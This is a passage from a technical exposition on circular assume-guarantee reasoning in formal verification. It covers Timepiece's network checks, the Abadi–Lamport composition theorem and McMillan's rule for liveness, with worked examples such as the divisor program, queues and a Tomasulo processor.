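|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | no route | length 1, tagged | length 1, tagged | length 1, tagged |
| d | no route | no route | length 2, tagged | length 2, tagged |
| e | no route | no route | no route | length 3, tagged |

Every route in the table has preference 100. Suppose a user writes false interfaces, according to which v and d have only untagged routes with preference 200. The check on v passes because it assumes that d offers a route with preference 200, which v prefers to the genuine route from w. The check on d also passes, because it assumes that v sends such a route. The false interfaces support each other, and the user wrongly concludes that e never receives a route from w.

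No two routes could sustain this, since each would have to be one hop longer than the other. The contradiction doesn't show in the interfaces because they don't limit route length. Length limits would exclude this particular case, but users write general interfaces so that they can leave out such details.

Timepiece gives each router an interface for every time t and makes two checks. First, the router's interface at time 0 must allow its initial route. Second, for every t, if the neighbours' interfaces allow their routes at time t, the router's interface at time t + 1 must allow the route that the router selects from them. Induction on t then shows that the interfaces allow every route that can occur in the model.

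The false interfaces fail the first check because v and d start with no route. If the user changes the interfaces to also allow no route, the check fails one step later. If d has no route at time 0, which its interface now permits, v selects the genuine, tagged route from w at time 1, and v's interface does not allow that route.

Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues also prove that routes eventually arrive. They require a specific deadline for each arrival, such as time 1 for v, time 2 for d and time 3 for e. As in the master and slave example, the deadlines turn "eventually" into a safety property. In the data-centre networks they tested, a message can reach any router within four steps, so no deadline was later than time 4.

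Other ways to break the circle have limitations. One earlier tool requires users to specify the exact route in each interface, but they may not know it, and it can change whenever the configuration does. Another proves only that unwanted routes never appear, so it cannot show that two routers are connected. Checking the routers in a fixed order, as in the one-way chain rule, fails in many real networks because routes travel in several directions at once.

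The separate checks can be much faster than checking the whole network at once. For a policy that filters routes, the whole-network check had not finished after two hours on a network of 80 routers, while Timepiece checked 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. But Timepiece was slightly slower than the whole-network check on the simplest reachability test, and on one harder test it reached the two-hour limit at 1,620 routers. Users also have to write the interfaces, which took at most 21 lines of code in each test.

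The guarantee applies to a model in which all routers update simultaneously, whereas real messages arrive after varying delays. With some common protocols, the network settles into the same final state regardless of timing, and the model captures that state, but with others the model represents only one possible run. Timepiece's method can be extended to messages that arrive up to one step late by checking each new route against everything the neighbours might have sent in the previous two steps. The induction still works because every message comes from an earlier time. But the interfaces may need to be more complicated, since they must allow for every combination of old and new routes that a router could receive.

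## The Abadi–Lamport rule

Abadi and Lamport turned the first-violation argument into a general proof rule. It covers any number of components, lets the combined system have an environment of its own, and allows guarantees to include liveness. The first version appeared in 1993, and a simpler, stronger one followed in 1994 and 1995.

### The Composition Principle of 1993

In 1993, Abadi and Lamport started from an informal principle. Suppose that a system X consists of components X1 to Xn, that we want X to guarantee M assuming E, and that each component Xi has its own assumption Ei and guarantee Mi. The principle has three conditions:

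- If every component provides its guarantee, X provides M.
- If the environment of X satisfies E and every component provides its guarantee, every component's assumption holds.
- Each component Xi guarantees Mi assuming Ei.

The conclusion is that X guarantees M assuming E. Abadi and Lamport acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, since the guarantees and the assumptions support each other. The "eventually" examples show that the principle is not always valid.

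One repair is to forbid using a component's guarantee to justify that component's assumption. With two components, E1 would have to follow from E and M2 alone, and E2 from E and M1 alone. This version is sound under some further conditions, although it is still circular, because M2 depends on E2, which depends on M1. It is also stricter than necessary. Abadi and Lamport proved that a component's guarantee may help establish that component's assumption, provided the proof uses only the safety part of each guarantee.

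The rule also requires each assumption to be a safety property that only the component's environment can violate after the initial state. The safety part of each component's guarantee must be a property that only the component itself can violate, and no step may belong to two components. These conditions rule out using a single property P as every assumption and every guarantee.

The 1993 theorem still used specifications of the form "E implies M". To exclude behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee first, it used an extra operator that picks out the *realizable part* of a specification, meaning the behaviours that a correct implementation could produce. Abadi and Lamport later decided that this operator was a mistake and that changing the form of the specification was better.

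### Holding one step longer

The new form is E +▷ M. Its definition applies properties to finite histories as well as infinite behaviours. A finite history satisfies a property if some infinite continuation of it does, and the empty history satisfies every property by convention. A behaviour then satisfies E +▷ M if it meets two conditions:

- For every n ≥ 0, if the first n states satisfy E, the first n + 1 states satisfy M.
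- If the whole behaviour satisfies E, it also satisfies M.

With n = 0, the first condition requires the initial state to satisfy M whatever the environment does, so the definition includes the base case of the induction. The second condition is needed for liveness properties, because no finite history can violate them.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, compare this form with "E implies M" and with an intermediate form, E −▷ M, in which M holds at least as long as E. Suppose that E first fails at step 5. The three forms then differ in how early they let M fail:

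| Specification | Earliest step at which M may fail | Ability needed to exploit the extra freedom |
|---|---|---|
| E implies M | 0 | predicting that the environment will fail |
| E −▷ M | 5 | reacting to the failure instantaneously |
| E +▷ M | 6 | – |

The difference matters for the queue bug that Agarwal and colleagues described, in which block B removes a packet from an empty queue and block A's guarantee fails one cycle later. In that history, B satisfies "E implies M" because its assumption eventually fails, but it violates E +▷ M because it breaks its guarantee while the assumption still holds.

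### Why a component cannot use the extra freedom

E +▷ M allows fewer behaviours than the other two forms, but Abadi and Lamport claim that it demands no more of a component and that all three forms allow the same implementations.

Suppose a component breaks M at step 3, and its environment breaks E at step 5. This behaviour satisfies "E implies M". But the component does not control its environment, and if the environment had satisfied E for ever, the resulting behaviour would have satisfied E and violated M. An implementation must be correct in every environment, so it can never break M before E fails. Similarly, a component that broke M only in the step at which E fails would have to respond to that failure within the same step.

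The 1993 paper makes the argument precise by treating a behaviour as the outcome of a game between the component and its environment. The environment chooses the initial state, and the two then take turns, with the environment adding any finite number of steps and the component adding one or none. The component wins if the resulting infinite behaviour satisfies the specification. A specification is *realizable* if the component has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. The realizable part of a specification contains only the behaviours in which the environment never had a chance to win.

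Abadi and Lamport prove that if E is a safety property that only the environment can violate, and M is a safety property that only the component can violate, then the realizable part of "E implies M" is E −▷ M. Every step in this model belongs either to the component or to its environment, so no step can break both properties. M therefore holds at least one step longer than E.

The claim depends on two conditions, one of which is that components react with a delay. A circuit whose outputs respond to its inputs within the same clock cycle could exploit E −▷ M, unless the model divides the cycle into smaller steps.

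The other condition is that the component cannot force its environment to fail. Suppose the component controls a flag, and E requires the environment to change x infinitely often but never while the flag is 1. If the component sets the flag to 1 and leaves it there, the environment cannot satisfy E, so "E implies M" requires nothing of the component. Under E +▷ M, the component must still keep the safety part of M until the environment makes a forbidden change. If a component can satisfy a specification by such a trick, Abadi and Lamport think the specification's author probably made a mistake.

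### Closure and frozen variables

The new rule uses two more operators. The *closure* of a property F, written C(F), is the strongest safety property that F implies. A behaviour satisfies C(F) if every finite beginning of it can be continued to a behaviour that satisfies F. A safety property is its own closure. The closure of "c eventually equals 1" is "true", the property that every behaviour satisfies, because any finite beginning can continue to a state in which c is 1.

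Abadi and Lamport write specifications in the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), usually as a starting condition, a condition on steps, and some *fairness conditions*, which require certain steps to happen eventually. The closure is normally the same specification without the fairness conditions. This is correct if the fairness conditions do not rule out any finite history that the rest of the specification allows.

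A liveness requirement can break this condition. In an example from the 1993 paper, a variable x starts at 0 and may change to 1 or 2. From 2 it may change to 3, but from 1 it cannot change again. Adding the requirement "x eventually equals 3" rules out the step from 0 to 1, so the closure forbids a step that the condition on steps allows. A specification is *machine closed* if its liveness requirements add no such restriction. Ordinary fairness conditions on steps that the specification already allows never add one.

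The second operator is E+v, where v is a list of variables. A behaviour satisfies E+v if it satisfies E, or if the variables in v never change after the step at which E fails. That step itself may still change v.

This operator lets us write "one step longer" as an ordinary implication. Suppose E and M are safety properties and v includes every variable that M mentions. If a component's specification together with E+v implies M, then the component satisfies E +▷ M. If E fails at some step of a behaviour that satisfies E+v, the variables in M do not change after that step. The implication therefore requires M to hold through that step, but does not depend on what the component does afterwards.

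### The Composition Theorem

The theorem starts from n components with specifications E1 +▷ M1 to En +▷ Mn. Its conclusion is that their composition satisfies E +▷ M, where E is an assumption about the environment of the whole system. Abadi and Lamport give three hypotheses, which are easier to follow with names:

- Assumptions: C(E) and C(M1), …, C(Mn) together imply every Ei.
- Safety: C(E)+v and C(M1), …, C(Mn) together imply C(M).
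- Full guarantee: E and M1, …, Mn together imply M.

The assumptions hypothesis lets an engineer justify each component's assumption from the guarantees of all the components, including its own, but the closures limit the engineer to the safety parts of those guarantees. The safety hypothesis requires the components to maintain the safety part of M up to and including the step at which the outside environment first fails. The full-guarantee hypothesis covers behaviours in which the environment never fails, and its proof may use liveness.

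The theorem's main practical attraction is that an engineer can prove its hypotheses by standard methods. None of them contains +▷, and each is a claim about a complete system, made up of the components and their environment.

The proof uses the safety parts of the guarantees to establish every component's assumption before it uses the liveness parts. The first-violation argument shows that the safety parts of all the component guarantees hold at least one step longer than C(E). If E holds throughout a behaviour, so do all these safety parts, and every Ei then holds by the assumptions hypothesis. Each component must therefore provide its full guarantee, including liveness, and M follows by the full-guarantee hypothesis.

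The copying processes show how this works. The two processes form a complete system, so E is "true". For the "always 0" case, Xc's specification is "d is always 0" +▷ "c is always 0". Xc satisfies it because c starts at 0 and copying takes a step. Xd's specification swaps the variables, and M says that both guarantees hold. The "eventually 1" case has the same form. The three hypotheses become:

| Hypothesis | "always 0" | "eventually 1" |
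|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | If c and d are always 0, then each of them is always 0. **True** | In every behaviour, c and d each eventually equal 1. **False** |
| Safety | If c and d are always 0, then both are always 0. **True** | Every behaviour satisfies "true". **True** |
| Full guarantee | If c and d are always 0, then both are always 0. **True** | If c and d each eventually equal 1, then both do. **True** |

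In the "eventually 1" column, the closure of each guarantee is "true", so the assumptions hypothesis requires c to eventually equal 1 in every behaviour. This fails for a behaviour in which both variables stay at 0. If the hypothesis used the guarantees instead of their closures, all three entries in that column would be true, and the theorem would imply the false conclusion.

### The divisor program

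Abadi and Lamport's *Decomposition Theorem* is for a designer who has divided a complete system into components and wants to replace each one with a more detailed version. In the divisor program, the more detailed versions are the copying ones. Let MA and MB be the specifications of the original components, and LA and LB those of the copying versions. The designer wants to prove that LA and LB together imply MA and MB.

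The copying version of A needs an assumption, EA: b changes only while a is smaller than b, and any step that changes b leaves a unchanged. EB is the same with the variables swapped. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- Assumptions: C(MA) and C(MB) together imply EA and EB.
- Safety: C(EA)+v and C(LA) together imply C(MA), and likewise for B.
- Full guarantee: EA and LA together imply MA, and likewise for B.

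The assumptions hypothesis refers to the original components, although the copying versions are the ones that will run. This makes the proof circular, because the copying version of B is known to behave like the original B only if EB holds. It also saves work, because the originals are simpler. The hypothesis is easy to check here. The original B subtracts only when b is larger than a, and doing so leaves a unchanged, so EA holds. The same argument for the original A gives EB.

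For the safety hypothesis, consider what happens if b does change at the wrong time. In the following history, A copies the value 12, and then a faulty environment lowers b to 4:

| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| b | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| A's copy of b | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| EA has held so far | yes | yes | no | no |
| a has followed MA so far | yes | yes | yes | no |

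The assumption fails at step 2, and at step 3 A subtracts the outdated 12 instead of 4. The guarantee has held exactly one step longer than the assumption, as the theorem requires. The wrong subtraction does not count against the copying version, because EA+v covers only behaviours in which a and b stay fixed after step 2.

The full-guarantee hypothesis adds liveness. If a stays larger than b, the original A must eventually subtract. The copying version's fairness condition prevents it from stopping forever partway through its loop. Under EA, b does not change while a is larger, so the copy is correct and the comparison leads to the subtraction.

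The safety hypothesis also blocks two abuses of the simpler rule. The first replaces both assumptions and both original specifications with "false". Since "false" fails in the first state, "false"+v allows exactly the behaviours in which a and b never change. C(LA) allows such a behaviour too, because without its fairness condition the copying version may do nothing, so "false" does not follow and the hypothesis fails. The second abuse uses MA itself as the assumption EA. The safety hypothesis then requires a proof that every step of LA obeys MA if all earlier steps did. This amounts to proving the safety part of MA from LA alone, so the circular argument doesn't help.

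Engineers can often avoid calculating E+v. Two properties are *orthogonal* if no single step breaks both. If M holds at least as long as E, and the two are orthogonal, then M holds at least one step longer than E. In the divisor program, no step changes both a and b, so no step breaks both EA and MA. The engineer can therefore replace C(EA)+v with C(EA) in the safety hypothesis and prove an ordinary implication. Maier's later requirement that two guarantees not block each other is the same idea in a more general setting.

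### Two queues that make a larger one

The Composition Theorem is meant for components that a designer might reuse in systems not known in advance. Abadi and Lamport's main example is a queue that stores up to N values. It receives values on a channel i and sends them on a channel o, using the two-phase handshake. The queue's specification assumes that the environment follows the protocol on both channels. It guarantees that the queue also follows the protocol, accepts a value only when it has room, and sends values in the order they arrived.

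Two such queues, Q1 and Q2, should together behave as a single queue of size 2N + 1 when Q1 sends to Q2 on a channel z. The extra place is the channel z, which can hold a value that Q1 has sent and Q2 has not yet accepted. With N = 1, the pair can store three values, such as 37 in Q2, 4 on z and 19 in Q1.

Q1 and Q2 rely on each other to follow the handshake on z. They also rely on the outside environment, which sends on i and receives on o. Each of the three controls different variables:

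| | Variables it controls |
|---|---|
| Environment | i.sig, i.val, o.ack |
| Q1 | i.ack, z.sig, z.val |
| Q2 | z.ack, o.sig, o.val |

Abadi and Lamport show that their first specifications of Q1 and Q2 do not together imply the specification of the large queue. They had written the specifications in an *interleaving* style, in which accepting a value and sending a value are always separate steps. However, Q1's specification does not mention the channel o, and Q2's does not mention i, so Q1 can accept a value on i in the same step in which Q2 sends one on o. The large queue's guarantee does not allow such a step, even though no value is lost.

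A second difficulty is more serious. Suppose Q1 sends a value on z in the same step that the outside environment acknowledges one on o. The large queue's assumption does not involve z, so it still holds. But both of Q2's inputs have changed at once, which violates Q2's assumption. Q2 may then send anything in the next step, so the composition can violate the large queue's guarantee even though the outside environment has satisfied the large queue's assumption.

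Abadi and Lamport therefore add an assumption, G, that no step changes variables from two different rows of the table. They prove that G and the two small specifications together imply the large one. To fit G into the Composition Theorem, they treat it as the guarantee of an extra component whose assumption is "true".

Given G, the proof takes the theorem's three hypotheses in turn. The safety parts of the two queues' guarantees, together with G and the outside environment's good behaviour, imply what each queue assumes. G also ensures that the variables in the large queue's assumption never change together with those in its guarantee. This makes the assumption and guarantee orthogonal, so the safety hypothesis can be proved without calculating with E+v. For the full guarantee, the proof matches each state of the pair with a state of the large queue containing the values in Q1 and Q2 and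 any value waiting on z.

G restricts how the model represents events and need not restrict the hardware. If two independent changes happen at about the same time, the model can put one before the other. A designer who is free to edit the specifications can build the restriction into them, for example by stating that Q1's steps leave o unchanged. G is for existing specifications that must stay unchanged.

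The alternative is to write specifications that allow simultaneous changes. The queue then needs a third kind of step, in which it accepts one value and sends another, and the claim about the two queues holds without G. But Abadi and Lamport found interleaving specifications usually easier to write and reason about. Without interleaving, the engineer also has to work out E+v explicitly.

### Fairness and liveness assumptions

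The queue's guarantee includes *weak fairness*, which means the queue cannot remain able to take a step forever without taking one. The queue can meet this condition even if the environment stops acting. If the receiver stops acknowledging values, the queue can no longer send, and once it is full it can no longer accept new values. It then has no possible step, so it still satisfies weak fairness.

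*Strong fairness* requires a component to perform an action infinitely often if the action is possible infinitely often. In the 1993 game, a component may be unable to guarantee this, because the environment can make the action possible and then impossible again before the component's next turn, and can repeat this for ever. The component then never gets a chance to perform the action, so it loses.

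The component can give a weaker guarantee, namely that it performs the action infinitely often if the environment never makes the action impossible once it has become possible. Abadi and Lamport recommend this form in general. The assumption E remains a safety property, and any liveness the component needs from its environment becomes a condition inside the guarantee, as in "if the environment is fair in this way, the component is fair in that way".

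Under the assumptions hypothesis, each Ei will normally have to be a safety property, because everything available for proving it is one. In principle, any specification E +▷ M can be rewritten to comply, since it is equivalent to one with the assumption C(E) and the guarantee "C(M), and if E then M". Abadi and Lamport describe this equivalence as "of intellectual interest only", and in practice they write the liveness conditions by hand.

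Rewriting a specification in this way does not make circular liveness arguments valid. For the copying processes, the assumption "d eventually equals 1" becomes "true", and Xc's guarantee becomes "if d eventually equals 1, then c eventually equals 1". Xd's guarantee is the converse. The assumptions hypothesis now holds, but the full-guarantee hypothesis fails. It requires "both eventually equal 1" to follow from the two guarantees, which are both true when neither variable ever changes.

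The theorem allows liveness to pass in one direction, from one component to another. If Xc guaranteed unconditionally that c eventually equals 1, and Xd guaranteed that d follows, then the full-guarantee hypothesis would hold for both. In the 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport compare their approach with Stark's, which handles liveness by requiring the user to find auxiliary assertions that explicitly break the circle.

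### How far Abadi and Lamport had tested the rule

By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied the Composition Theorem only to what they called toy examples. They had also used the Decomposition Theorem on a few toy examples without difficulty, but they expected it to be most valuable for systems too complex to verify easily by hand. Their evidence was one substantial project, still under way, in which Kurshan and Lamport were verifying a multiplier circuit.

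Each stage of the multiplier combines four multipliers of one size into a multiplier for numbers twice as long. This calls for a proof by induction on size, in which the conclusion about one stage becomes a premise at the next. A more general version of the Decomposition Theorem allows this by including an environment assumption for the whole system, which gives its conclusion the same form as its hypotheses about the components. Kurshan and Lamport combined reasoning in TLA with an automatic verification tool, COSPAN, and used the theorem to divide the work so that COSPAN never had to handle the complete circuit.

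Abadi and Lamport thought that decomposition would be enough for most practical purposes. An engineer who specifies a component for use in one system knows what surrounds it and does not need a general specification of the form E +▷ M. They also state that the Decomposition Theorem is complete for proving that one composition implies another, but they attach no significance to this. The theorem simplifies a proof only if each component works correctly under a simple assumption.

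While working on the 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport several times convinced themselves of incorrect results about realizability, and found the errors only when they tried to write structured proofs. They again wrote detailed proofs for the 1995 paper, but the original referees did not read them. The editor proposed publishing the theorems without the proofs, but eventually found a referee who checked every step and reported three minor errors, all easy to correct. Confidence in the theorem therefore rests on unusually careful checking of the proof rather than on wide use.

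Lamport later became sceptical of compositional reasoning. The abstract of *Composition*, his paper for a 1997 symposium, concludes that such reasoning is of little use once one removes distracting questions of language and looks at the underlying mathematics. Commenting on the paper, he called deducing a system's properties from those of its separate processes "rather silly". His objection concerns the usefulness of such proofs and does not affect the soundness of the theorems.

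## McMillan's rule

The Abadi–Lamport rule lets components rely on each other only for the safety parts of their guarantees. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) presents a rule, designed for model checking, that also works for some liveness guarantees. The user gives the SMV proof assistant the properties to prove and a list of which proofs rely on which, and SMV turns these into formulas that a model checker can test.

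### What "constrains" means

The rule uses linear temporal logic (LTL), in which a formula is true or false at each step of a behaviour. The formula "q until r" is true at a step if r is true at that step or a later one, and q is true at every step before then. "q constrains p" is short for:

not (q until not p)

Evaluated at step 0, "q until not p" describes a violation in which p fails at some step although q held at every earlier step. "q constrains p" excludes this, so p must hold at each step if q held at all earlier steps. In the following behaviour, q first fails at step 2:

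| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q holds | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| p must hold | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

At step 0, p must hold whatever q does. After step 2, p may fail at any time, even if q becomes true again.

Rushby gives the rule for two components as follows:

- ⟨H⟩ X1 ⟨P2 constrains P1⟩
- ⟨H⟩ X2 ⟨P1 constrains P2⟩
- Therefore ⟨H⟩ X1 || X2 ⟨always (P1 and P2)⟩

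H is a helper property that both proofs may assume, and it can simply be "true". The copying processes satisfy both premises if P1 is "c is 0", P2 is "d is 0", and H is "c and d both start at 0".

"c is 0" is a *state condition*, meaning that whether it holds can be decided from a single state. If q and p are both state conditions, "q constrains p" means the same as Abadi and Lamport's (always q) +▷ (always p). A finite history satisfies "always q" exactly when q holds in each of its states, because the history can continue by repeating its last state. The definition of +▷ therefore requires, for every n ≥ 0, that p holds in the first n + 1 states if q holds in the first n, which is the same requirement as in the table. The definition's second condition, about whole infinite behaviours, adds nothing here because the first already makes p hold at every step if q does.

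The two forms differ when q and p are about the future, and this difference lets McMillan's rule handle liveness. Filippidis (2019) compares several such stepwise operators from the literature and works out how they are related.

### Several properties and an order among them

McMillan's general rule proves a whole set of properties together. The user arranges them in a *well-founded order*, one with no infinite descending chain. For a finite set, this only means that no property may come below itself. The proof that p is true at time t may then use two kinds of assumption:

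- **Delayed assumptions** say that a property was true at all times before t. Any property in the set may serve as one, including p itself.
- **Same-time assumptions** say that a property is true at time t. Only properties below p in the order may serve as one.

If every property passes its check at every t, then all of them are true at all times.

In McMillan's printed theorem, the restriction to lower properties applies to the delayed assumptions, which appears to be a slip. The surrounding text applies it to the same-time assumptions, as does *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) when it restates the rule. Read literally, the printed version would let an engineer assume p at time t while proving p at time t, and so prove any property.

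The proof of soundness, which Namjoshi and Trefler spell out in their 2010 paper, extends the first-violation argument. Suppose all the checks pass but some property is false at some time, and let k be the earliest such time. Several properties may be false at k, so choose one, m, that has no other false property below it. All of m's delayed assumptions are true, because nothing was false before k. Its same-time assumptions are also true, because they lie below m. The check on m therefore implies that m is true at time k, contradicting the choice of m.

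McMillan's theorem represents each component as one more formula, which describes what the component does. Namjoshi and Trefler's version refers to components explicitly. For each property, the engineer chooses some of the components, but not all, and checks only those. Choosing all of them would still be sound but would mean checking the whole system.

### The proof graph

Users of SMV express these choices as a *proof graph*. Each node is a property, and an arrow from p to p′ means that the proof of p′ assumes p. The user can mark an arrow as a *unit-delay edge*, in which case the proof of p′ at time t assumes p only up to time t − 1. In a finite graph, every cycle must contain at least one unit-delay edge.

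For example, take three variables that form a loop. At each step, x takes the present value of y, and y takes the present value of z. The variable z starts at 0 and afterwards takes the value that x had one step earlier. The graph has three nodes, one for each of these properties:

| Property to prove at time t | Property it relies on | Latest time it may assume |
|---|---|---|
| z is 0 | x is 0 | t − 1 |
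| y is 0 | z is 0 | t |
| x is 0 | y is 0 | t |

The arrows run from x to z, z to y, and y back to x. The arrow from x to z is a unit-delay edge. The claim about x at time 5 depends on the claim about y at time 5, which depends on the claim about z at time 5, which depends on the claim about x at time 4. If z took the present value of x instead, the cycle would have no delay, and all three variables could change to 1 together.

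Every cycle in the graph must contain a delay, so a single delay may not be enough. Suppose y takes the larger of the present values of x and z. The proof about y then needs another arrow from x, which creates a shorter cycle between x and y. This cycle has no delay, so the graph breaks the rule, even though the longer cycle still has one. The restriction is justified here because x and y can both become 1 while z is still 0.

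A property on a cycle must have the form "always p". A property outside all cycles can have any form, and proofs that depend on it may assume it without any limit on time, as in the one-way chain rule.

### Induction over the arrival of requests

Many liveness guarantees have the form "whenever a request arrives, an answer eventually follows". This is "always p", where p is the formula "if a request arrives now, an answer eventually follows". Like any LTL formula, p is true or false at each step, although an observer may not be able to tell which at the time. For example, p is false at step 7 if a request arrives then and no answer ever follows.

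If such a guarantee fails, there is an earliest request that never receives an answer, and the first-violation argument can start from that request. The induction is over the times at which requests arrive and sets no limit on how long an answer may take, unlike the deadlines that Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues use for network routes.

Agarwal and colleagues remark that an inductive proof of liveness may seem surprising, since no finite record can violate a liveness property. They explain it by distinguishing "p is false at cycle n", which may depend on the whole future from cycle n onwards, from "p fails at cycle n", which means that the record up to cycle n already contains a violation. McMillan's induction needs only the first kind of statement.

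The rule still rejects the false conclusion that the copying processes both eventually reach 1 when they start at 0. At time 0, "d eventually equals 1" constrains "c eventually equals 1" only if c eventually equals 1 without any assumption about d. Xc cannot guarantee that, because d may stay at 0. Allowing a same-time assumption doesn't make the proof work either. The proof about c may assume at time t that d eventually equals 1 only if the property of d is lower in the order. The proof about d then has no assumption to use at time 0, so the check of Xd fails.

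Now let d start at 1, with c still starting at 0 and each process copying once per step:

| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule can prove that each variable equals 1 infinitely often, even though each process relies on the other for liveness. The property to prove at every time t is that the variable equals 1 at t or later. The proof for c uses the property of d as a same-time assumption. If d equals 1 at t or later, then c equals 1 one step after that. The proof for d uses the property of c as a delayed assumption. At time 0 it needs no assumption, because d starts at 1. At every later t, it assumes that c equals 1 at t − 1 or later, which implies that d equals 1 at t or later.

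Abadi and Lamport's form would not provide a delay here. No finite history violates "d equals 1 infinitely often" or "c equals 1 infinitely often", so E +▷ M reduces to "E implies M" for these two properties. "Constrains" is stricter because it compares the truth of the inner formulas step by step, even when their truth depends on the future.

### Rushby's machine-checked proof

McMillan only sketched the argument for soundness. Namjoshi and Trefler proved soundness more formally in their conference paper, but Rushby found the proof hard to follow and thought it did not convey the basic intuition. Rushby's own proof, checked with the PVS theorem prover, begins by defining the formulas of LTL and stating when an infinite sequence of states satisfies each one. A program is a relation between each state and its possible next states, and the composition of two programs permits exactly the steps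 that both permit.

Two lemmas then translate "always" and "constrains" into statements about numbered steps, and the induction described earlier completes the proof. The PVS theorem allows P1, P2 and H to be any LTL formulas, so it confirms that the two-component rule is sound for liveness formulas as well as state conditions.

Programs in this formalisation have no starting condition, so the user must put any facts about the initial state into H. The theorem covers only infinite sequences of states, so it doesn't apply to runs that get stuck. It also doesn't cover same-time assumptions or proof graphs. Rushby thought that extending it to any number of components would be a technical challenge for the prover and would bring no further insight. He also noted that the rule is sound but incomplete.

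### Instructions that wait for each other

McMillan's main example is a processor that uses *Tomasulo's algorithm*, which executes instructions out of order. Each instruction waits in a slot called a *reservation station* until its operands, the values it works on, are available. If another instruction has yet to compute an operand, the station holds a tag that identifies that instruction. Once the operands arrive, the waiting instruction moves to an execution unit. Its result returns on a shared bus, which clears the station and delivers the value to any instruction waiting for it.

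The following short program shows the mutual dependence, with one instruction entering at each step:

| Enters at | Instruction | Execution unit | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 0 | r1 := r5 + r6 | A | nothing |
| step 1 | r2 := r1 × r7 | B | the result from step 0 |
| step 2 | r3 := r2 + r1 | A | the results from steps 0 and 1 |

Unit B needs a result from unit A, and then A needs a result from B. An engineer therefore cannot prove that every unit eventually produces its results by verifying the units one at a time in a fixed order.

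McMillan instead proves two properties of every reservation station:

- **Operand liveness:** if the station holds an instruction, each operand eventually arrives.
- **Result liveness:** if the station holds an instruction, its result eventually returns and clears the station.

Operand liveness and result liveness depend on each other, because an instruction's operands are the results of other instructions and it can't run without them. But a producer always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that consumes its result. To prove operand liveness for an instruction present at time t, we therefore need only assume result liveness up to t − 1, which makes this dependency a unit-delay edge in the proof graph. The edge in the other direction needs no delay, so the proof of result liveness at time t may assume operand liveness at t.

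In the short program, the result of the third instruction depends on its operands at step 2. Those operands depend on the results of instructions that entered at steps 0 and 1. The instruction from step 1 depends on the one from step 0, whose operands are already in registers.

The tutorial page *The circular compositional proof* (2003) shows how to separate the two checks. In the proof about operands, the user lets the result bus carry arbitrary values, constrained only by result liveness. In the proof about results, the user frees the operands in the same way. The model checker then never has to handle both halves of the processor in full.

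The halves are still too large if the processor has many stations and registers, so McMillan divides the proofs into cases. Each case of operand liveness concerns one consumer station, one producer station and one register. With n stations and n registers there would be n³ cases, but the stations are interchangeable, and so are the registers. SMV therefore needs to check only two cases, one where the producer and consumer use the same station and one where they use different ones. It also reduces the register numbers to two values and the station tags to three.

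Each case of result liveness concerns one execution unit. McMillan had to refer to the future in these cases, because the processor has not yet chosen a unit when an instruction enters its station. Each case assumes that the instruction will be in a particular unit the next time its station is marked as issued. This is always true of at least one unit, and trivially true of every unit if the station is never marked as issued, so the cases cover every possibility.

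The final proof consists of five model-checking subgoals with at most 20 state variables each. Generating and checking them took 3.2 seconds of processor time on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units, which no direct search of the combined states could establish. The proof assumes that the arbiters, the circuits that choose between waiting instructions, are fair, since an instruction that an arbiter always passed over would never finish. The 3.2 seconds do not include the time people spent finding the two properties, dividing the proof into cases and deciding where to put the delay.

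### Applying the rule to a real deadlock

Agarwal and colleagues applied McMillan's rule to their earlier example of a deadlocked master and slave. The master guarantees that it will eventually accept each write response, and the slave guarantees that the second half of a read will eventually follow the first. The naive circular rule had allowed proofs of both guarantees.

Agarwal and colleagues tried every way the rule permits to prove the slave's guarantee. On each of the two blocks, they checked it first with delayed assumptions alone, then with the master's guarantee added as a same-time assumption. All four checks failed. The master's guarantee passed its checks on the master, but the conclusion also requires proving the slave's guarantee.

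The failing run on the slave shows why the delay can't help. The slave's guarantee is false in the first cycle, when the master accepts the first half of a read whose second half never comes. The master's guarantee is true in that cycle, and the write response that will block the queue comes later, so assuming the master's guarantee in that cycle or earlier ones doesn't exclude the deadlock.

In the Tomasulo processor, each instruction depends only on instructions that arrived earlier. In the deadlock, the read depends on a later write response, which in turn depends on the read. The naive rule failed to detect the deadlock because it let the slave assume the master's guarantee at later times too.

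Agarwal and colleagues also found that the rule is easy to misstate in SystemVerilog, the usual language for writing hardware properties. A plain assertion applies at every cycle, so if an engineer writes "q constrains p" as one, the tool treats each cycle as step 0. Since p must always hold at step 0, the check then requires p at every cycle, without using q. This mistake is safe but defeats the rule's purpose, because the check can reject a component that meets the real premise. To avoid it, the engineer has to have the tool evaluate the formula only from the first cycle after reset.

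A 2009 change to the language made a more dangerous mistake possible. Before then, engineers could write "if a, then b after zero or more cycles" to mean that b must eventually follow a. Under the 2009 standard, the same expression is true of every behaviour, even if b never happens, so an engineer who reuses an old liveness property may see it pass on any circuit. Agarwal and colleagues report that the tools typically give no warning, and recommend the newer "strong eventually" operator, which requires b to happen.

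### When arrival times give no order

In some systems, later requests can delay an earlier one, but every request still finishes. Gotsman, Cook and colleagues study such systems in *Proving That Non-Blocking Algorithms Don't Block* (2009). In the programs they study, several threads share a data structure, such as a stack, without locks. To add an item to the simplest of these stacks, a thread reads the pointer to the top item and prepares a new item. It then uses a *compare-and-swap* instruction, which changes the pointer only if it still has the value the thread read. If another thread has changed the pointer, the first thread starts again.

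An operation can fail because of another that began later, so induction over arrival times doesn't apply. A thread can keep failing forever if new operations keep arriving. These stacks guarantee only *lock-freedom*, which means that some thread always eventually completes its operation. Gotsman and colleagues show that lock-freedom is equivalent to the simpler claim that any finite number of operations running in parallel all finish.

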